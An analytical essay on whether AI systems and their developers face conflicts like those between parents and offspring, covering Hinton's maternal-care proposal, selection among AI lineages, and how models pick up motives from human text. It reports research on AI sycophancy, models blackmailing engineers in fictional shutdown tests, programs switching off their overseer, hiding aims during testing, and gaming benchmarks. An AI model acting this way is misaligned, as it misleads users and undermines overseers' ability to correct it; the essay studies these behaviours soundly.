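Hinton's proposal makes the AI the parent, so it doesn't rely on a child's affection. In August 2025, he called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He has kept to the idea since, though at a conference in Toronto he described it only as the best he could do so far (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

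The reversal helps in one respect. A seal mother withholds milk because giving more would leave her less able to raise later pups. A carer with no other young has no such loss (*C* = 0), so her rule changes from "give if *B* is greater than *C*" to "give if *B* is greater than 0". That is also the best rule for the pup, so the zone of conflict disappears. An AI has no other young in the biological sense, so it has no evolved reason to withhold anything from the people in its care.

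A seal mother gives milk because half of her genes are in the pup. An AI without reproductive interests would lack this evolved reason to give, as well as the reason to hold back. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton explains that evolution put a huge amount of work into letting the baby control the mother. She can't bear its crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she really does care about it. Under his proposal, developers would have to do for the AI what evolution did for mothers.

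Hinton wants the AI to care more about people than about itself, and to care unconditionally. Its designers would have to do better than natural selection, which made maternal care conditional. If babies control their mothers, they do so within limits that help the mothers pass on their genes. Mothers wean young that still want milk, and some of the earwigs in the breeding experiment ate their own eggs. A canary chick that begs harder than its foster mother's own chicks gets little more food from her.

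Another difficulty is that an AI looking after humanity would have billions of people to care for. Suppose it counted everyone's welfare equally and had one dose of a medicine that would raise Ann's chance of survival by 0.30 or a stranger's by 0.40. It should give the dose to the stranger. But if Ann values a stranger's life half as much as her own, she will want the dose herself, since 0.30 is more than 1/2 × 0.40. Her disagreement with the AI has the same structure as the seal pup's conflict with its mother, with Ann's concern for strangers in place of relatedness. Even perfect maternal care would therefore not end disagreement between the AI and each person in its care, though the disagreement would probably be tolerable, like the kind people have with a fair hospital.

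Hinton answers the worry that a clever AI would rewrite itself by saying that it would not want to. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report in Spanish, describes how he compared such an AI, at the Starmus festival in October 2026, to a mother who might long to sleep while her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This reasoning holds if the AI is motivated by the baby's welfare, but not if it only wants the crying to stop, since it could then make itself deaf. Hinton's account of mothers includes both motives, and developers would have to be sure that they had produced the right one.

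In the preprint *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) uses a very small simulated world to examine where the care could come from. A few people become thirsty, and a program can either bring them water in time or earn reward from a task of its own. Balogh proves that if neither the program's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the people, changing which outcomes count as harmful makes no difference to what the program learns, so someone has to supply the care from outside. This is close to true by definition, but it rules out the idea that care will appear by itself as a system becomes more capable. It doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, because they learn from human writing and ratings, which contain a lot of information about what helps and harms people.

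Balogh then builds care into the program directly. The program learns how acceptable each action is from a fixed list of harms, and a veto blocks unacceptable actions whenever a better one is available. In 486 test episodes, the protected programs caused no avoidable harm. In the basic design, the veto holds no matter how large the reward for the program's own task. This guarantee depends on the veto and the rules for updating the program staying protected. Balogh has no general result on whether the program would choose to keep them, so Hinton's claim that a caring AI would not want to stop caring remains untested.

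### Comparing an AI with a child

If an AI comes into conflict with its developers, three questions help compare that conflict with the biological case. The first is which decisions the two sides contest. A mother and her pup agree on the feeds that matter most to the pup's survival. An AI that fought its developers only over being switched off would, by contrast, agree with them on most decisions but not on one of the most important.

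A pup's genetic stake in its siblings limits its conflict with its mother, and so does its need for her to stay alive. An AI has no genetic stake, but it may depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. That dependence could end, as a pup's need for milk does.

The third is whether the developers can remove the conflict. They can change an AI's training objective, data and weights, whereas a seal cannot change how closely her pups are related once they are born, or redesign their appetites. This ability helps only if the developers notice the problem and the AI does not stop them from correcting it. Even in Balogh's small world, a program that can switch off its "mother" during training gains by doing so once the reward for care is small enough compared with the reward for its own task.

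## Are AI systems selected for their own survival or for usefulness?

Step 2 of the argument is that a trained AI has no reproductive interests, because success in getting copied did not shape its behaviour. But developers release some models and abandon others, and they often build the next model from the weights, data or design of the last one. This produces an AI lineage, in which later systems inherit something from earlier ones. So some kind of selection acts on AI, and what this means for step 2 depends on which traits it favours.

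### Intelligence without a survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. A ram's horns help it win fights without making it want to fight. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through natural selection.

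Zador and LeCun's best example is the Asian elephant. Females live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so the difference must come from what each gains by fighting. This is good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate, but it does not show that only natural selection can.

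In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the survival instinct evolved because living things must keep rebuilding themselves. An organism has to take in food, turn it into its own parts and get rid of the waste, or it dies. Natural selection therefore favoured organisms with internal mechanisms that steer them away from danger in advance. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen traces all values, including human ones, to such mechanisms.

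A chatbot has no such mechanisms. It produces answers for other people, while the staff of a data centre keep it supplied with electricity. If the power failed, the program would stop, and it would do nothing to get the power back. People keep a technology if it helps them to achieve their own goals, and in Heylighen's view machine learning automates this choice by strengthening the responses that people approve of. AI therefore has "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, and he expects it to be submissive and flattering rather than dominant. (He rejects on separate grounds the idea that AI would seek power as a means to other goals.)

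The power cut is a weaker example than it seems, because a chatbot that only answers questions could not restore its power supply whatever its values. But Heylighen's main point does not depend on this example. A system that people keep because it is useful has a very different history from an animal that had to feed and defend itself.

Neither article discusses parent–offspring conflict by name. Both support step 2 by arguing that no evolutionary process gave AI an interest in its own survival. They also conclude that AI would not try to dominate people, which is close to step 4, the claim that an AI would conflict with its developers less than children do with their parents. That conclusion also requires assuming that nothing except natural selection would give AI a drive to dominate.

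### Natural selection without biology

Dan Hendrycks thinks AI undergoes natural selection. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection takes place if individuals differ (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (heredity), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).

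These conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to technology. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. As Internet Explorer failed on more and more websites, it lost its users to Chrome. Microsoft has since replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

AI systems also meet the conditions for selection. They vary because companies and armed forces want different systems for different purposes. They inherit traits because developers modify or imitate earlier models, and even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. And people copy some models far more than others.

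Hendrycks argues that commercial and military competition will make selfish traits spread among AI systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, a company that tells its AI never to break the law may lose business to one that tells its AI not to get caught, because the second AI has more options. A company that checks every decision its AI makes may also lose to one that lets its AI act alone.

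His clearest example compares an AI system that operators can easily switch off with one that has become so much a part of daily work that switching it off would cause trouble. Operators will switch off the first more often, so the second is more likely to survive and spread.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each run one AI system, half of them easy to switch off and half hard. Every year the companies scrap 40% of the easy systems and 10% of the hard ones, then replace them with copies of the remaining systems, in proportion to their numbers. After the first year's scrapping, 300 easy and 450 hard systems remain, so 60% are hard to switch off. The ratio of hard to easy systems grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 each year. After five years, 88% of the systems are hard to switch off, although nobody intended this and no system tried to survive.

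In this example, being hard to switch off serves the AI lineage's reproductive interests because it spreads the lineage's heritable information. If a process like this shaped later models' behaviour, step 2 would be false for them.

### The domestication answer

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore become selfish. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigm and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. In a paradigm case, individuals copy themselves with high but imperfect fidelity, small variations are plentiful, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Marginal cases lack some of these properties. For example, empires grow and outcompete one another but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses spread at different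 rates but never mutate.

AI development differs from a textbook case of natural selection in several ways. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from one another, so their systems don't have separate lines of descent. Engineers can also redesign a system in one large step, with some idea of what the change will do. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people choose which systems to keep, and do so with a purpose.

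Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. Some fighting dogs are vicious because their breeders wanted that trait instead.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes dog breeding, to show that natural selection acts on AI. But they argue that his claim that natural selection usually produces selfishness is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what gets selected.

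One test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Humans decide which dogs mate, but most house cats choose their own partners, so cats are at best partly domesticated. By this test, current AI is domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not create it by competing with other models and copying itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their successors. Even then, humans will at first decide which systems get computing resources, and so which lineages grow.

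This control can make hard systems rarer even though they last longer on average than easy ones. Suppose the 1,000 companies in the example scrap systems at the same rates as before but replace every scrapped system with an easy one, because they want to be able to switch it off. After one year there are 550 easy systems and 450 hard ones. Because no hard systems are copied, their number keeps falling by 10% a year, to about 295 after five years.

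Boudry and Friederich are right that we cannot tell from Lewontin's conditions which traits will spread. Hendrycks could accept this and reply that real companies will choose whichever replacement systems make the most money, not the ones that are easiest to switch off. This is a disagreement about how buyers and developers behave, which evolutionary theory cannot settle.

In one respect, AI may be easier to domesticate than animals were. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, points out that sheep and pigs still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. Breeders had to work against a survival instinct that the animals inherited from their wild ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors, although it learns from the writing of people, who have such an instinct.

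### Dangerous breeds and hidden motives

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could have complete control over which AI systems it copies and select them for how well they kill. Those systems would be domesticated in the same sense as dogs bred to attack, which sometimes attack their owners.

Boudry and Friederich also discuss the objection that an AI might behave well during testing and hide its real aims if it already valued its own survival and knew how developers choose among models. They agree that a selfish AI would probably do this, but reply that the objection presupposes selfishness and so cannot explain where it came from. For natural selection to be the explanation, each generation of models would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting against the trait. They know of no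 good reason to expect this.

This is a good reply to Hendrycks, who claims that selection will make AI selfish. It is less helpful to a defender of step 4, who has to consider conflict from every cause. An AI might get a selfish aim from human writing or a flaw in its training, and domestication might fail to remove the aim because the AI hid it. Boudry and Friederich say their argument does not rule out such cases; it implies only that natural selection would not have caused them.

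Bad behaviour can also survive testing when no system has a motive to hide it, because developers cannot select against a trait they have no way of detecting. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Ten cheat on every kind of task, and another ten cheat only on tasks that the tests leave out. The tests eliminate the first ten, but the second ten remain among the 90 that pass. Their share rises only from 10% to about 11%, which is not the steady build-up that Hendrycks's argument needs.

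### Objections from evolutionary biologists

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI evolution in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they think the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections.

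One objection is that breeders and AI developers select for different kinds of traits. Farmers chose animals and plants for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which didn't affect whether humans stayed in control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other animals largely because we have more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be.

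The chess example shows that greater ability need not bring a desire to escape control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas a more general AI, unlike cattle bred by farmers, might understand the people who test it and influence their decisions. Cognitive ability does not give an AI a motive to resist its developers, but if the AI had one for some other reason, greater ability would make that motive harder to correct.

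Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can copy and modify, so hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread. The group thinks this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated people. Dog breeders wanted different things and so produced many kinds of dog, and he expects a variety of AI users to make a single selfish type less likely.

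This answer is correct when people want different things. But if most users share a preference, such as for answers that agree with them, the people selecting AI systems will push AI in the same direction even if they choose independently.

The exchange continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Boudry published a short commentary. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its observable behaviour (its "phenotype"). Behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also describe a trade-off between how useful an AI is and how well people can control it.

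Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that people will probably judge AI by its surface features and that this carries some risk. He points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. But their mistakes affected fewer people. A dog with a hidden fault endangers the people around it, while a hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy, and millions of people may be using them.

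A system can also fall between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply it. They propose that developers assess a system's ability to evolve, as well as its capabilities and deceptiveness.

### Can buyers recognise a safe AI?

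If people breed AI for what they want, and they want it to be safe, competition should make it safer. Boudry and Friederich think this happened with air travel. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards.

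Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from technologies such as nuclear reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing coolant, and can design rules for each. AI has so many uses that nobody can list its possible failures in advance, and even its developers often don't understand how a model reached its answer. Boudry and Friederich think this makes AI harder to regulate but gives no reason to expect selection for selfishness.

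The comparison with air travel has another weakness. A plane crash is obvious, and it doesn't make passengers prefer the airline. But someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out it was bad, and may like it. Buyers can select only for the quality they perceive, so selection for usefulness may become selection for seeming useful.

Hendrycks pointed out in 2023 that when people reward an AI for true answers, they are rewarding it for answers they believe to be true. If they are wrong, the AI does better by agreeing with them. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what would be best for them.

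A small bias among users is enough to favor a flattering model. Suppose a developer compares an honest model with a flattering one in 100 conversations each. In 80 conversations the user is right, and each model gets 70 approvals. In the other 20 the user is wrong. The honest model corrects the user and gets 10 approvals, while the flattering model agrees with the user and gets 18. The flattering model therefore gets 88 approvals in total and the honest model gets 80. A developer who releases the model with more approvals will release the flattering one, although it is worse in 20 conversations and better in none.

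### Evidence from sycophancy

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test results were favourable.

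The episode supports both sides. Selection for approval made the model more flattering in a single update, as Hendrycks and Heylighen would expect. OpenAI then noticed the trait and removed that version, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But the flattery was so crude that users made fun of it, and a milder form might have stayed.

Milder forms seem to be common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted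 the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

The last result matters most here because, if people return to the model that flatters them, a company that counts returning users will tend to keep that model. The experiments show that this pressure exists, but they did not follow any model over several generations, so they don't show how far it has changed AI. For some users the harm may be much worse than a prolonged quarrel. Heylighen cites reports of people who developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their unhealthy beliefs.

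GPT-4o is also a real example of a system that was hard to switch off. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment therefore kept the model in service for about six more months, with no sign that the model tried to bring this about. But OpenAI made every decision, including the last one, as one would expect of a domesticated system.

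### Engagement and benchmark scores

Müller and colleagues point out that even if developers select AI systems for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement, meaning the time and attention users give. Boudry accepts this but does not count it as blind selection. He compares the platforms to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. The harm came from people who wanted to make a profit, so calling the cigarettes selfish would explain nothing.

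AI systems can also be selected for their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, produces coding agents that modify their own code. Agents that score well on two benchmarks, one of which tests fixing software bugs, produce more modified descendants. Müller and colleagues think such methods bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry considers this domestication, because humans chose the benchmarks.

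He seems right about that, but human control of the benchmark does not ensure that the score measures what people want. If an agent found a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug, the trick would spread as easily as a real fix. A measure becomes less reliable the more people rely on it as a target. Heylighen describes the same problem in schools and universities, where teachers under pressure to raise exam results teach to the test, and researchers whose careers depend on how many papers they publish split their work into many weak ones.

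### What kind of conflict does this leave?

Boudry thinks that talk of AI deception is misleading because a chatbot gains nothing by deceiving. A moth whose wings mimic something else benefits because its genes spread if the trick works. According to Boudry, a chatbot's propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

The premise that an AI has no reproductive interests is roughly true of a single model after release, since its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but it is not true of a lineage of models. Developers train later models on users' ratings and are more likely to build on a model that people like. A tendency to win approval can therefore spread from one model to the next, even if the model wins it by misleading people. In the technical sense, the lineage has a reproductive interest in approval, even if no model in it has a motive to survive.

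Step 2 is therefore too strong for a long series of commercial models. A weaker replacement is that, as long as humans control which systems get copied, an AI lineage's reproductive interests lie in whatever those humans reward.

That still leaves room for conflict, and begging in young birds is a fairly close comparison. A chick can exaggerate its hunger, much as an AI can seem more useful than it is. In Charles Godfray's model, chicks signal their hunger honestly because begging lowers their own fitness. An AI loses nothing comparable by flattering users, so nothing keeps it from seeming more useful than it is unless developers check for flattery and penalise it.

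A seal and her pup would be in conflict even if the mother knew exactly how much each feed would help, because the pup would still gain from some feeds that she should refuse. Under domestication, by contrast, an AI lineage gains at its selectors' expense only if they misjudge it. If they could see everything a model did and what came of it, they would stop copying the models that harmed them.

Better tests would therefore narrow this conflict, though they could never narrow the one between seals. Such tests would not protect people who have no say in which AI is chosen. A company might know that its chatbot makes users lonely and dependent, and keep it because it is profitable. An army might know exactly how dangerous its AI weapons are to civilians, and use them anyway. In both cases the AI does what its selectors want, and the conflict is between them and the people it harms.

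## Can an AI have human motives without the interests that produced them?

Even if a trained AI has no reproductive interests, as step 2 of the argument claims, it might still fight for its survival if it picked up that motive from human writing.

### Motives that outlast their purpose

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people mostly compete for sex, fame and power, and hardly ever try to have as many children as they can. Even tyrants did not try to father thousands of children, though most had the means. The desires for fame and power, like the desire for sex, have persisted even though they are no longer tied to having children.

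Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality and never falls ill. They expect that nearly all parents would eventually want it, because parents care about their children and not about DNA.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, objects that natural selection favours inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal gains no fitness from extra copies of its DNA in every cell, so parents would lose nothing if their children had no DNA but still passed on the family's traits. The essay adds that most people want a future full of people like themselves, and that desires which seem to distract from reproduction may have helped it. For example, people with a stronger urge to have babies might never have built the industrial civilisation that led to a population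 explosion. A reader replied that nobody could measure this, whereas babies can be counted, and that people have far more of them than they would by chance, though far fewer than they could.

The reader seems right, but the argument here does not depend on how well human desires match fitness. It requires only the weaker claim, which the essay accepts, that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another.

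### Officials without heirs

The eunuchs, or castrated men, who served in Chinese emperors' palaces provide a rough test of what happens to ambition when someone cannot have children. A common explanation for employing them is that a man without sons has no dynasty of his own to put ahead of the emperor's. If officials threatened their rulers only for the sake of their descendants, eunuchs should have been safe to trust with power.

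Some eunuchs were apparently loyal. *Power emasculated* (Hoeckelmann, 2020) discusses the historian Fan Ye, who wrote in the fifth century about six eunuchs from before 221 BC. Fan praised four, including Guan Su, who served the state of Chu well. Of the other two, one threw the state of Qi into chaos and one did great harm in Song. This evidence is weak, because Fan lived more than 600 years after these men and gave each only a few words. He also did not attribute their loyalty to childlessness. He guessed that courts used eunuchs because a lack of vital energy made them gentle.

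The late Tang court is much better documented. From the reign of Emperor Dezong (779–805) onward, eunuchs controlled the palace, the army in the capital and the provinces, and parts of the civil government. Their power grew out of rulers' trust in them. In the University of Arkansas' *Impotent Power*, the historian Tsai describes how a eunuch of 13 or 14 might look after a prince of five or six. They grew up together, and if the prince became emperor, the eunuch became one of his closest confidants. By 835 an emperor and his officials were trying to wipe the eunuchs out, but the eunuchs defeated them, according to Teacup Media's *Eunuchs in Chinese History (Part 2)*. Their power ended in 903, when a general had all but 30 of several thousand eunuchs killed.

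Castration did not prevent dynasties, because eunuchs could adopt heirs. In about AD 129 an emperor allowed each eunuch to adopt one son, who could inherit the eunuch's wealth, estates and titles. Cao Cao, honoured after his death as Emperor Wu of the Wei dynasty, was the grandson by adoption of a eunuch. Under the late Tang, some eunuchs passed high office to their adopted sons, and Hoeckelmann writes of "eunuch dynasties" in *Power Emasculated*.

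Later historians despised eunuchs and blamed them for the dynasty's decline, so their stories of eunuch wickedness deserve some suspicion. Hoeckelmann therefore also uses tomb inscriptions, which survive for 72 Tang eunuchs. These portray the men more kindly, as husbands, fathers and loyal relatives, but also record the offices they held. Holding office does not prove disloyalty, but the Tang case shows that men who could not have children still sought power and tried to pass it on.

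These men still had reproductive interests, because many kept in touch with their birth families. A man's relatedness to his brother's child is 1/4. If a eunuch's influence helped his brother raise two more children, the eunuch's inclusive fitness rose by 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, as much as from one child of his own. In this respect he resembled a sterile worker ant. His efforts for an unrelated adopted son are better evidence of a motive that persisted after it stopped serving reproduction.

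The eunuchs of the Tang court had human brains, with the drives that evolution had given them, and an AI does not. The eunuchs' ambition is therefore evidence that childlessness does not remove ambition, but it is not evidence that an AI would be ambitious in the first place. If an AI has human motives, it must have got them in training.

### How predicting text can teach motives

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its score for each word is log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that word. Suppose that in a story a doctor tells Maria she has a month to live, and the next sentence is "She was terrified." A model that gives "terrified" a probability of 0.2 scores −1.6. A model that has learned nothing about how people feel about death might give it 0.001 and score −6.9. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the weights raises the probability of words expressing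 fear after such news. To predict what a daughter will do when her father falls ill, a model needs some representation of how much she cares about him and what she would give up to nurse him.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its training as an assistant. In the story the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. He puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model must keep track of what both characters want.

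This doesn't make the model ambitious, just as writing about a murderer doesn't make a novelist want to kill anyone. But developers then train the model to write one particular character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues think an AI assistant's behaviour depends largely on this character's traits, which the model infers by, in effect, working out what sort of person would give the answers in its training examples.

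Their account explains a surprising result. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, but writing bad code on request only shows a willingness to do what was asked.

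The assistant character sometimes shows traces of the human writing it was learned from. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a common example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded such a goal. If they are right, a dangerous assistant would probably have familiar human faults, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

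### Changing how AI appears in the training text

Developers can test part of this account by changing the text about AI in a model's training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

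The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The bad action always offered something useful for many purposes, such as survival or resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
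|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% rates do not show a strong preference for power. The documents about bad AIs had a small effect in the situations they covered and none in others, while the documents about good AIs had a large effect in both.

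All four models then received the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one first trained on text about good AIs. Oddly, the model first trained on text about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

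These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they only chose between two written options. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and they could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The experiment changed only what the models read about AI. Every model still read about human characters, such as greedy kings and loyal daughters, so we can't tell how much those characters contributed to the bad choices that remained.

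Anthropic has tried something similar with its models, some of which had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of test runs, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame Claude's blackmail attempts on gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and so did not prepare it to act on its own with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. The Euronews headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), leaves out the training gaps. Kutasov and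 colleagues' experiment added good stories but did not remove bad ones, so it does not show that bad stories caused the blackmail. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence that writing about AI can make a model behave worse.

### Imitation or a stable motive?

Human writing also contains much care and fairness. Heylighen thinks models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that reasoning like a human does not imply wanting power like one. These two claims are hard to combine, because history books and novels are full of people who want power, and a model that can learn fairness from text can presumably learn ambition from it too. Heylighen could reply that later training rewards usefulness, and so keeps the fairness and removes the ambition, which is plausible for behaviour that developers can observe.

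Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might care about kindness roughly as people care about genetic fitness. They expect that, just as people invented contraception, an AI would find ways to satisfy its version of friendliness that were only a "pointless shadow" of what anyone intended. For example, an AI that liked being thanked might prefer being thanked by a billion simulated users to helping one real person.

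This prediction relies on a comparison with evolution, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* identifies a weakness in that comparison. Natural selection could change only genes, which build a brain that learns, so it had no direct way to set an adult's goals. AI training adjusts the network itself, which should give developers finer control than evolution had, though perhaps still not enough.

Even if a model merely imitates a character and wants nothing, it can do real harm. If it plays a blackmailer and has access to email, the victim receives a real threat. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant character accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour, or whether the underlying network could have aims of its own.

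If an AI's motives are the outcomes it consistently works towards, an imitated motive is unstable, because it depends on the role the AI is playing and may disappear when that role changes. A stable motive would still guide the AI's behaviour if the AI were given another name, faced an unfamiliar situation, or had to give up something else to act on it.

Some of Claude's misbehaviour fails the first of these tests. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name should make little difference to a model with a settled wish to sabotage research or a settled objection to it.

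Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested stability more thoroughly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models chose crews for trading ships. They first trained one version on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

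The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the practice examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit only 46% of the time. The charter version also became more sensitive to cost, giving up the charter more often as the fair crew became more expensive.

In conversation, however, the altered charter version was almost indistinguishable from the original. It could state the rules and still claimed to prefer them to profit. A model's stated preferences are therefore poor evidence of its motives. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap when the same model gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

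Good behaviour during training is not enough evidence of a stable motive either. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that a model might take the assistant to be a sincerely helpful character or one that only pretends to be helpful. Both characters would act identically in training, so training could not correct the mistake. Evidence from inside the network may help. Marks and colleagues describe an internal pattern that becomes active when a model reads quotations from immoral characters. Researchers could increase or reduce a model's misbehaviour by strengthening or suppressing this pattern. If one such pattern drove a model's choices under many names and in many situations, that would be good evidence of a stable motive.

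Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and warn that AI companies may use different methods. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while the 164 examples pushed the other way. Motives learned from text may last only as long as later training is consistent with them. If so, ambition that an AI copies from text is less alarming, but we also can't rely on kindness it learns that way.

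### The conflict a copied motive could cause

An AI with motives copied from people would probably contest the same things people do, such as survival, status and who is in charge. These disputes could be serious even if they were rare.

Learned affection or fairness could limit the conflict, much as relatedness does in a family. Children evolved attachments to their parents along with selfish desires, but a model could copy an ambitious character without copying that character's love for anyone. A copied fear of death would give an AI a reason to protect the people who kept it running, but only while it needed them.

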